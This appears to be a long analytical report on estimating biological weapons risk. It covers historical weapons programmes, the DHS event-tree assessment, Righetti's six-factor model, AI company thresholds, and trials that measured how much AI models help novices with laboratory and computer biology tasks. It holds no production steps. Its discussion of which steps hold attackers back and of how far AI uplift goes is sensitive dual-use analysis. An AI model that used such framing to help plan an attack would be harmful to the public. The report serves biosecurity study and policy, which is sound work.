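Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also has a practical reason to stress the difficulties, though this does not make her history wrong. Schar School's *Are We Fighting the Wrong Battle in the War of Bioweapons?* (2024) summarises her preferred policy, which is to persuade governments and terrorists that these weapons are not worth developing. There is some evidence that calling the weapons easy to make does harm. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. Aum's leader came to suspect that the Americans had said such things on purpose, to get terrorists to waste their time.

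### Does the old record still apply?

All five programmes ended by the mid-1990s. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, asked whether the argument would hold for newer gene-editing methods, and which parts of the work would still depend on practised skill. Montgomery pointed out that the Soviet programme's failure with its new generation of weapons is poor evidence about the underlying science, because the organisation was in such a bad state that almost any project there might have failed.

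In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the fear of AI as the latest version of an old prediction that each new technology will let untrained people do what used to take experts. She argues that a model still provides written instructions, and that a novice can't tell when they are wrong. Some analysts reply that AI can supply tacit knowledge by helping people solve problems as they arise. She answers that they are considering only tips that somebody could put into words, while other skills are unconscious, or belong to a team or to an organisation's way of working. She also objects that most assessments look at the early stages of making a weapon and ignore the rest.

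In the interview she said she couldn't rule out that AI could help, and that analysts should ask how much a tool helps a particular user instead of jumping "from zero to 100". One of her examples, a chatbot that had invented quotations from a nuclear expert, is out of date because models have improved enormously since then. Her points about hands-on skill and teamwork don't depend on chatbots making things up, so better models don't refute them in the same way. Even so, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the importance of tacit knowledge, and trials of AI assistance are a better test of its importance than history is.

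History is also a weak guide to how long a barrier will last. The interviewer suggested that her argument might show only that new tools spread slowly, so the danger could be small next year but perhaps larger in ten years. She replied that after a decade of gene editing, scientists were still learning how it worked. That supports the interviewer's reading as much as hers, because tools that spread slowly can still become widely usable. All the evidence also comes from organisations made up of people, who have to trust, teach and supervise one another. If an AI system could do much of the work itself, analysts would have to assess that system directly.

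### The usual organisation and the exceptional one

Organisations that set out to build these weapons have mostly taken longer than outsiders expected and achieved less than their resources suggested, and small secret ones have done worst. The nuclear cases, which different researchers collected for different reasons, show the same pattern. An analyst who hears that a group has bought equipment or collected scientific papers should therefore not assume that it is close to a weapon.

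The same record is much weaker evidence about a rare actor with unusual skill, patience or protection. If 95% of organisations that try to make a working weapon fail, to use an invented figure, there is still a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts will succeed. North Korea is a real exception. It is poor, isolated and ruled by one family, and anyone judging only by Hymans's averages would have expected it to fail, yet it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

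The statistics are even weaker for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. No known biological programme has shown that it could cause one, and nearly all of the 23 in the study that Paxton cites had other aims. If all 23 had been trying, the calculation behind the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the chance of success at about 12% per programme. If only Aum Shinrikyo counts, there has been one failed attempt, and the upper bound is 95%, which is too high to be informative.

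Montgomery asked why, if these weapons are so hard to make, governments shouldn't let their enemies waste money on them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had made them, that American intelligence has a poor record of judging such programmes, and that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". By her account, an analyst can't dismiss a particular actor just because others have failed. The assessment has to start with who the people are, what they can already do, and whether anyone is likely to interrupt them.

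## How is the risk of a biological attack turned into a number?

The history of weapons programmes shows how often organisations fail, but not how probable a particular kind of attack is. To estimate that, analysts often combine many smaller judgements in an event tree, a diagram that splits a pathway into steps and gives each branch a probability. Engineers developed the method to estimate the chance of nuclear reactor accidents that had never happened. The US government later applied it to bioterrorism.

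### How an event tree works

Suppose a group attempts an attack once every ten years on average. It chooses method A 70% of the time and method B 30% of the time. The police stop 80% of attempts with A and half of those with B. An attack that goes ahead kills 1,000 people on average with A, and 400 with B. (All these numbers are invented.) The analyst multiplies along each branch:

method A: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 14 deaths a year

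method B: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 400 = 6 deaths a year

Adding the branches gives 20 expected deaths a year. Each probability must account for the earlier steps on its branch. The police stop 71% of all attempts, but using that average for both methods would give 24 deaths instead of 20.

A tree of any size works the same way:

expected deaths per year = sum over all branches of (attempts per year × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ × average deaths at the end of the branch)

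Here each *p* is the probability of one step, given everything that came before it.

### The 2006 assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an event tree to rank 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would kill people with them. A National Research Council committee reviewed the work, and the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) explains the method.

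The tree had 17 stages. Some were decisions by the terrorists, and others were chances for the authorities to notice or stop them. Each stage had between 2 and 28 branches, which made up to a billion paths possible. Many ended early because the attempt failed or the authorities intervened, so the largest tree for any one agent had 192,928 scenarios.

Experts, most of them from the contractor Battelle, supplied thousands of probabilities, each with a range of uncertainty. For each agent, a computer drew one value from every range, calculated the probability of every branch of the tree, and repeated this 500 times. A separate model estimated how many people would die at the end of each branch. If the terrorists used a given agent, a typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. It therefore added only a few millionths of a death to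 the total, which was the sum of a great many such scenarios.

The committee's interim report called the method "adequate but incomplete". Its final report recommended that nobody use the assessment for decisions until DHS had fixed it. In a reply to a January 2008 draft, DHS (2008) said most of the criticism came from misunderstandings.

### Errors, missing units and excess detail

DHS admitted to one mathematical error. Its tree allowed for terrorists who succeed once and then attack again. If each further attack has a probability λ of escaping interception, the expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − λ), so a group that escapes 90% of the time would average ten. For that group, the formula in the 2006 report gave 1.25 and Battelle's correction gave 91.

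DHS called the original formula a typographical error and said it could have changed the absolute risk by a factor of about two, not ten. It also said the error did not affect the published results, because these showed only the agents' relative risks. That is right as long as the error multiplied every agent's risk by the same factor.

The committee's other two mathematical objections concerned how the computer sampled the probabilities. DHS gave a detailed answer to both, but the 2006 report is classified, so outsiders can't check who is right. One admitted error and two disputed ones don't justify the committee's claim that there were many errors.

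The committee's objection to the missing units was stronger. DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28, so that the shares added up to 1, and had not published the total. If a new alarm system cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, no number in the results would change. DHS replied that it had explained the calculation and that its customers in the White House wanted relative rankings. Even if both statements are true, a government can't use a ranking to work out whether bioterrorism kills ten people a year or ten thousand, or how much to spend on preventing it. DHS's defence of the faulty formula also depends on this omission, because the error would have mattered if the report had given numbers of deaths.

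The committee also thought the tree had far more detail than the evidence could support. It recommended merging some stages and asking experts for single probabilities instead of ranges, because only the average of each range affects the expected result. DHS answered that the ranges show leaders how uncertain the estimates are. An expert who is sure that a probability is 10% and one who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 19% give the same average, but a decision-maker would want to know how sure each expert is.

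Errors at different steps may be correlated, which is another reason to keep the ranges. Suppose two steps each have a probability of either 1% or 19%, with equal odds. If the two are unrelated, the average chance of passing both is 1%. If experts have misjudged both in the same direction, the chance is either 0.01% or 3.61%, which averages 1.8%. Still, 17 stages of expert opinion don't contain more evidence than the experts already had, and the recommendation to merge stages stands.

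### Terrorists as chance events

The National Academies committee's most important objection was that DHS had assigned fixed probabilities to each of the terrorists' choices, as if they were failures of a reactor valve. A terrorist group can plan around a defence, whereas the rate at which a valve fails doesn't depend on which failures the engineers have guarded against.

Suppose the government in the invented example finds a way to stop every attack with method A. In the tree, the 14 deaths a year from A disappear and the 6 from B remain, so the defence seems to prevent 70% of the deaths. But if the group hears about the defence and uses B every time, the calculation becomes 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 400 = 20 deaths a year, the same as without the defence.

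DHS replied that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered what terrorists want and how they decide. One committee member had accepted at a meeting in 2007 that analysts could do this. The analysts may well have given a good estimate of what terrorists would choose given the defences of 2006, but nothing in the tree revised that estimate when the defences changed. DHS would have had to question the analysts again about every new defence it considered.

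These guesses about choice also strongly affected the ranking. The experts gave about an 80% chance that terrorists would pick one of three agents. An agent could therefore rank highly because it was deadly or because experts expected terrorists to choose it, and the charts didn't show which.

DHS objected in turn to the committee's preferred alternative, in which terrorists always choose whatever will do the most harm. DHS argued that terrorists don't know what that is, since even the US government can't always predict the consequences of an attack, and that they have other aims besides killing as many people as possible. The objection is fair, because the committee's approach shows the worst case rather than the likely one, and the committee itself said the estimate would be conservative. An analyst can calculate the risk once with fixed choices and again with a perfectly informed attacker.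 A defence that looks good in both calculations is probably worth having.

DHS also asked two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to poll other specialists, among whom they found no consensus against using event trees for terrorism. A simpler method that DHS had run alongside the tree agreed with 75% to 80% of the tree's priorities. The committee therefore went too far if it meant that the ranking was worthless. But its objections about units and adaptive adversaries are still valid for choosing between defences, which was the main reason to have an assessment.

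The dispute barely addressed catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. DHS said that only 6 of the 28 agents were contagious. The published results also had no units, so they couldn't have shown the chance of 830 million deaths.

### Righetti's six factors

Righetti's 2025 model is much simpler than the DHS tree. It gives absolute numbers, and readers can change its assumptions in an online calculator. It covers only the risk that a lone actor makes a virus and starts an epidemic with it. A lone actor is an individual or a group of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, so Aum Shinrikyo would be too large to count. An epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

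Righetti multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a virus if nobody interfered
- the share of those who could also carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of people the epidemic would kill.

The first three factors give an estimate of about 89,000 people worldwide who could carry out an attack, with a 90% credible interval of 23,000 to 405,000 (the range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value). Very few of them would want to, so the yearly chance of an attack is about 1%, and the chance of an epidemic is 0.15%. Righetti's summary table labels the third factor as the share of people who would be caught, but the calculation treats the same number as the share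 who would get through.

Counting graduates is fairly easy, but nobody has good data on how many people would try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimated about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates from recorded cases of terrorism, and 0.1 per million people from a comparison with plots to kill American presidents. The record is also incomplete. For one poison, public sources list about one case in the United States every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

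Righetti then asks what would happen if AI passed two thresholds. AI would pass the first if, in a controlled trial, it raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete a specified laboratory task. It would pass the second if a panel of security experts rated attack plans made with AI as satisfactory. In a graver scenario, AI or some other tool also helps to identify a more dangerous virus. None of the scenarios includes new safeguards.

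Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. The table shows central estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Scenario | Estimate by | Chance of an epidemic per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further help from AI | Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| | All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
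| | The 6 experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| AI passes both thresholds | Righetti | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| | All 11 reviewers | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| | The 6 experts | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |
| AI also helps find a more dangerous virus | Righetti | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |
| | The 6 experts | 0.8% (0.09–7.2%) | 68,000 (3,000–1.1 million) |

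When AI passes both thresholds, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have less training, and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try. Righetti assumes that more of them would try once AI had made success more likely, which allows slightly for attackers adapting. This assumption matters because the factors multiply. In a test that changed only the figures for science graduates, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when the graduates were much more capable and below 33,000 when they were much more willing to try, but exceeded 100,000 when they were both.

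The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker support than it looks. They read a draft containing Righetti's estimates before giving their own, and some of their individual ranges didn't overlap at all. One reviewer found it hard to treat the second and third factors separately because they were "too intertwined". Another wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". (How far anyone should trust such surveys is a question in itself.)

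The experts' figures are also not quite consistent with each other. Their median estimate for the chance of an epidemic triples when AI passes the thresholds, but their expected deaths rise by less than 50%. This can happen because each figure in the table is the median of separate answers, and multiplying medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the product.

### Why the answer is 2,000 and not 3,750

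Righetti reports about 2,000 deaths a year, the median of 100,000 simulations, although the central values (0.15% and 2.5 million) multiply to 3,750. The same property of medians probably explains the difference.

The 2.5 million seems to be a mean rather than a median. If the values in Righetti's range, from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, follow a log-normal distribution, which is symmetrical on a scale where each step multiplies by ten, the median is halfway between those limits on that scale, at 1 million. A few very large values pull the mean up to about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500 deaths a year, which is fairly close to 2,000. Rounding and the shapes of the other distributions could account for the difference. The figure of 3,750 is too high for a median because it comes from multiplying what is probably a median chance by a mean death toll.

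Righetti calls the 2,000 "expected deaths", but an expected value is normally a mean. If three equally plausible sets of assumptions gave 100, 2,000 and 40,000 deaths a year, the median would be 2,000 and the mean about 14,000. If Righetti's simulated results are roughly log-normal, an interval of 146 to 35,000 implies a mean of about 9,000 deaths a year, more than four times the headline figure. For the scenario in which AI passes both thresholds, the mean would be above 50,000, compared with Righetti's figure of 14,000.

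The median is reasonable for someone who wants a typical guess. But a government weighing the cost of a defence should use the mean, because it includes the unlikely cases in which the defence would save the most lives.

### From 10 million deaths to 830 million

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. Righetti's main range for deaths in one epidemic goes up to 10 million, and the range for the gravest scenario goes up to 100 million. These ranges leave out the most extreme 5% at each end, so the model doesn't strictly rule out a larger epidemic. But the probability it implies for one depends on the shape of the distribution far beyond the range Righetti set out to estimate.

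Taken at face value, the log-normal distribution implies that about one epidemic in 1.3 million would kill more than 830 million people. With a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic, the chance of one that deadly is about one in 800 million per year.

According to the curves fitted to historical epidemics by Corral and by Cirillo and Taleb, between 1.4% and 10% of epidemics that kill a million people go on to kill 830 million. About half the epidemics in Righetti's distribution kill more than a million. Combining these figures gives a yearly chance between one in 95,000 and one in 13,000, thousands of times higher than the log-normal figure.

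None of these is a sensible estimate of the risk. The historical fits include medieval plagues, and a virus that a lone actor could make might be much less dangerous than the worst natural ones. The forecasters Righetti consulted thought human action was far less likely to cause epidemics with more than 100 million deaths than the historical data would suggest. The calculation shows only that the answer can change by a factor of thousands while all of Righetti's estimates stay the same.

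Righetti had a milder form of this problem when estimating the average number of deaths in an epidemic. Most of the average came from epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, which have almost never happened. Most of the estimates drawn from past epidemics lay between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when Righetti left out epidemics of that size.

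Someone who cites this model to support a claim about killing a tenth of humanity therefore has to show separately that a deliberately started epidemic could grow that large despite modern medicine and government efforts to stop it. They also have to say how likely that is. Raising the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1% makes a catastrophe of that size about seven times as likely only if the additional epidemics are as likely as the others to grow that large.

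### Thresholds for AI companies

Righetti built the model to help AI companies decide which test results should worry them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, but a test score doesn't show how many people might die. Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, so the 12,000 additional deaths a year from passing both thresholds amount to a loss of about $100 billion. Righetti concludes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Using means instead of medians would make the case several times stronger.

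In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) wanted a minimum threshold that all three companies could share. They multiply attempts, success rate and severity as usual, once with AI and once without, and take the difference. They then adjust the difference for how the company releases the model. A model open to the public through the company's servers counts as 1, one with tighter access counts as less, and one that anybody can download may count as more.

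They found too little evidence to set a numerical limit for biological attacks, whereas for cybercrime they could start from an estimate that it already does about $500 billion of damage a year. Sophisticated attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often they happen, how often they succeed or how much harm they do, so experts' estimates can't be checked against results. Anterola and colleagues assign no values to the number of attacks or the deaths per attack.

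Instead they describe what a limit might look like. For example, it could take effect if AI doubled an attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of simulations. The simulations would need estimates of how much AI helps at the steps that hold attackers back most, and those estimates don't yet exist. Laboratory trials could supply some of the evidence.

They also warn that multiplying the probabilities of each step can understate the risk when an attacker has alternatives. If two independent routes past an obstacle each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. A model with one fixed probability per step can fail to account for an adversary who adapts by trying another route.

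Righetti was willing to publish numbers and Anterola and colleagues were not, but they disagree less than this suggests. The top of Righetti's interval for yearly deaths without further help from AI is 240 times the bottom. Numbers this uncertain can help a company compare scenarios and see which assumptions matter, but they are a poor basis for a precise limit that an outside auditor would have to enforce.

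The thresholds in use also refer to disasters of very different sizes. California's law on advanced AI covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Anthropic's upper biological threshold, as it stood in April 2026, covered weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. An AI model could cross both without anyone having estimated how much it adds to the chance of 830 million deaths.

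## What do experiments with AI models add?

Righetti's estimates and the AI companies' thresholds both depend on uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than without one. The most direct way to measure uplift is a trial in which everyone attempts the same work but only some people get a model.

Until 2025 AI companies could rely mainly on written biology tests, because a model that scored lower than experts seemed unlikely to give anyone expert help. Then OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because it doesn't show that a model would help a beginner do laboratory work. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when an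 answer is wrong, and carry out the instructions by hand.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind so far. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) The research non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

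From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks in basic laboratory skills. Staff gave them safety training and told them the goal of each task, but not how to reach it. Three of the tasks made up a core sequence. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main question, which was how many people in each group would complete all three. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each result came from.

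Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759). The trial therefore gave no sign that AI helped people finish, which surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions about it.

Some results suggest that AI helped people get further. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was on a task that 69% of the AI group completed, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed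 the first four. A few capable people can therefore put their group ahead on a whole series of steps. A statistical model of how far each person got gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

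### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so luck matters a great deal. If two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have had the higher success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

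The researchers had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. A trial with 150 participants would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. At the success rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 86%. From this they concluded that the trial probably rules out an average effect greater than 2.6 times. The analysis is weaker evidence than a test they had planned in advance, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar averages.

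In the trial's internet group, which worked without AI, 55%, 18% and 12% of participants succeeded at the three core tasks, according to Active Site. Multiplying those rates suggests that about 1% would complete all three, but 6.6% did. One reason is that participants had to pass one of the tasks before they could start another. Another is probably that some people are better at laboratory work than others. An analyst who built an event tree from the average success rate at each step would have underestimated the number of successful novices about fivefold.

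### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done this kind of work. All ten attempted a routine three-day procedure, five using the internet and OpenAI's o1 model and five using the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. In groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

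After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but its individual results add up to two. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with uplift.

The pilot is more useful as a guide to designing a trial. AI can't improve results much if most people can do the task without it, and Romero-Severson and colleagues decided that theirs was too easy. Active Site had the opposite problem, with tasks that were too hard. The Los Alamos team also found that a model's usefulness can depend on details that written tests leave out. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could see and speak, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

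### Large gains at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from AI when people worked only at a computer. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests. Some novices had access to several AI models from 2025, and others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the most demanding problems.

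Novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. On one virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

The comparison with experts is not quite fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten people did all the written tests, so those results depend heavily on a few individuals. But the gap between novices with and without AI is large and appears on seven of the eight tests. On several tests, the AI models alone scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

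### How can both results be true?

The explanation can't be only that AI provides knowledge but not practical skill. Suppose a person needs both a correct plan and the skill to carry it out, and only one person in ten has the skill. If AI raises the share of people with a correct plan from 20% to 60%, the share who succeed rises from 2% to 6%. Few people succeed in either group because few have the skill, but people with AI still succeed three times as often.

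Active Site's results make a threefold gain unlikely, so AI probably improved people's plans in the laboratory much less than it improved their test answers. This may be partly because the internet group had time to catch up. Someone with eight weeks and access to YouTube can eventually find most of what they need. That would fit with AI making people faster without making more of them succeed.

Bad advice from the models seems to have been another reason. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding people back. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes, so a new trial might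 find more uplift.

This weakens the trial as evidence that the need for practical skill will keep protecting the world from novices, because wrong answers stop being an obstacle once the answers improve. However, Rodriguez and colleagues can't know how many of the misled participants would have failed later anyway, and checking a newer model's advice doesn't show whether beginners could follow it.

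### Have newer models overtaken the trial?

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and companies have since replaced all the models it used. A member of METR who helped run the trial describes its result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. But the first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models yet.

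Indirect evidence suggests that the gap between test scores and laboratory work has not closed. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI models the records of real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria for a good choice. They could usually interpret the earlier results but rarely chose the right experiment without a hint. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. The test had only 20 tasks, all in drug discovery and genomics, and each model attempted each task once.

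Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern in legitimate research, citing a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* suggests that tests may miss this gap because many use images and charts that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and contradictory results.

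### Trials that stop at a written plan

Because laboratory trials are slow, companies also ask people to write plans and have experts grade them. Amazon ran one of the largest such studies, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts planned invented attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some used an unreleased AI model and others used an ordinary search engine, and the graders didn't know which tool each person had used.

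The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to improve an existing one. They found no material uplift for biological weapons by this strict standard, though a smaller improvement could have gone unreported. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biology cases, so good explanations again didn't lead to much better results.

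Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are opinions about what might have happened. The invented attacks were meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and 100 is about one eight-millionth of a tenth of humanity.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial, which the company ran before releasing its Beam model in November 2026. Novices wrote plans with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Beam gave less help, judging by the graders' scores. Reflection is now running laboratory trials for more capable models.

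A company deciding whether a single release makes things worse can sensibly compare the new model with an existing one, but this method can miss gradual change. If each of ten successive models made people 10% more likely to succeed than the last, no single comparison would look alarming, but together the ten would multiply the success rate by about 2.6.

### Novices or experts?

Some researchers think that novices are the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that how much AI helps may depend on what users already know, and that experts may use it to fill gaps in neighbouring fields. A trained person is also more likely to notice a bad answer. Active Site found no evidence that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped, but it checked this on only one task, and all its participants were close to beginners.

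Even a modest improvement for an expert can matter more than a large one for a novice. Suppose that AI raises an expert's chance of success from 20% to 30%, and a novice's from 0.1% to 0.26%. The novice has gained 2.6 times and the expert only 1.5 times, but the expert's chance has risen by ten percentage points and the novice's by 0.16. It would take more than 60 novices to add as much risk as the one expert. (These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that all of them are equally likely to try.)

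There is some evidence that experts deserve the attention. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of people using Anthropic's Claude models for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic made the cases public in September 2026, and all five involved scientists. Such research can have peaceful purposes, so the cases don't show that any of the scientists meant harm.

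METR's writer wants trials with expert teams to start soon but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. The research might also be dangerous.

### What experts and companies conclude

Expert opinion is divided. Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND in December 2025, concluded that existing AI models already increase the risk of biological weapons. They also warned that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge and inadequate tests may create a false sense of security. They did not run a trial to measure how much better people do with AI. Active Site's result, published two months later, is evidence against a large effect on novices in mid-2025. But the later finding that bad advice partly explains this result supports Brent and McKelvey's warning about relying on tacit knowledge.

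Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, stressing how hard it is to join the stages of a project. None of the trials provides evidence against this. Active Site's participants worked on separate tasks, with equipment and materials provided, and never had to combine the tasks into one project.

Anthropic has grown more worried in its assessments. In June 2026 it judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, published that September, considers two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic couldn't say with confidence that Mythos 5.1 had crossed this threshold, but treated it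 as though it had. A model crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a team would need to develop a new weapon, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not.

The first verdict is a precaution. Anthropic can't rule out that its model can help amateurs make biological weapons, but it hasn't shown this, so it is wrong to report that "Anthropic says its model can". Both verdicts are a company's judgements about its own product and rest partly on ratings by small panels of experts. With its safeguards in place, Anthropic considers the remaining risk at the lower threshold low but not negligible.

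Safeguards are an important difference between a trial and ordinary use. Active Site tested models without the usual filters to find out what they could do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. The public gets the version with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research have to apply for the other.

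### Which part of the estimate do the trials inform?

Laboratory trials mainly help estimate the second factor in Righetti's model, the share of people who could do the laboratory work if nobody interfered. The volunteers had no wish to hurt anyone and didn't have to hide from the police. None of the trials measures how many people would want to attempt an attack, whether a release would start an epidemic, or how many people would die.

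Righetti's first threshold for AI is a gain of ten percentage points among science graduates. A standard calculation from Active Site's counts puts the upper limit of the gain on the full core sequence at about seven points, below the threshold. (This is compatible with the 2.6-fold increase that the trial couldn't exclude, because the true success rate without AI could be lower than 6.6%.) On the task with the clearest difference, however, the observed gain was 13.5 points. The comparison is rough because Active Site's volunteers were mostly undergraduates, but whether the models of mid-2025 had crossed the threshold could depend on which task an assessor chose.

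## How far can experts' and forecasters' probabilities be trusted?

Experiments can't measure how many people will attempt an attack or how many would die in it, so analysts ask people for their judgement and combine the answers, which they call elicitation. The DHS event tree and the reviews of Righetti's model both used elicitation for individual steps. Some researchers instead ask people directly how likely a catastrophe is.

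### From opinions to a number

Probability estimates depend partly on who gives them. Experts know the subject, but Jane Booker, who studies elicitation, writes that experts on nuclear war tend to put too much weight on the few facts they have, expect outcomes that suit their views, and anchor on their own experience. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but a reader of the tournament report says that record covers questions that resolve within two years.

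Wording can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about human extinction, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) suggested that a percentage makes people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among experts, who already had views, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

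Researchers usually report the median because a few extreme answers can shift an average a lot. In a 2005 survey, 79 experts estimated the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. The average was 29% and the median 20%. Four people answered 100%, which accounted for five of the 29 percentage points. But a median can hide a large minority. If 51 experts say 0% and 49 say 50%, the median is 0%.

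### The 2022 tournament

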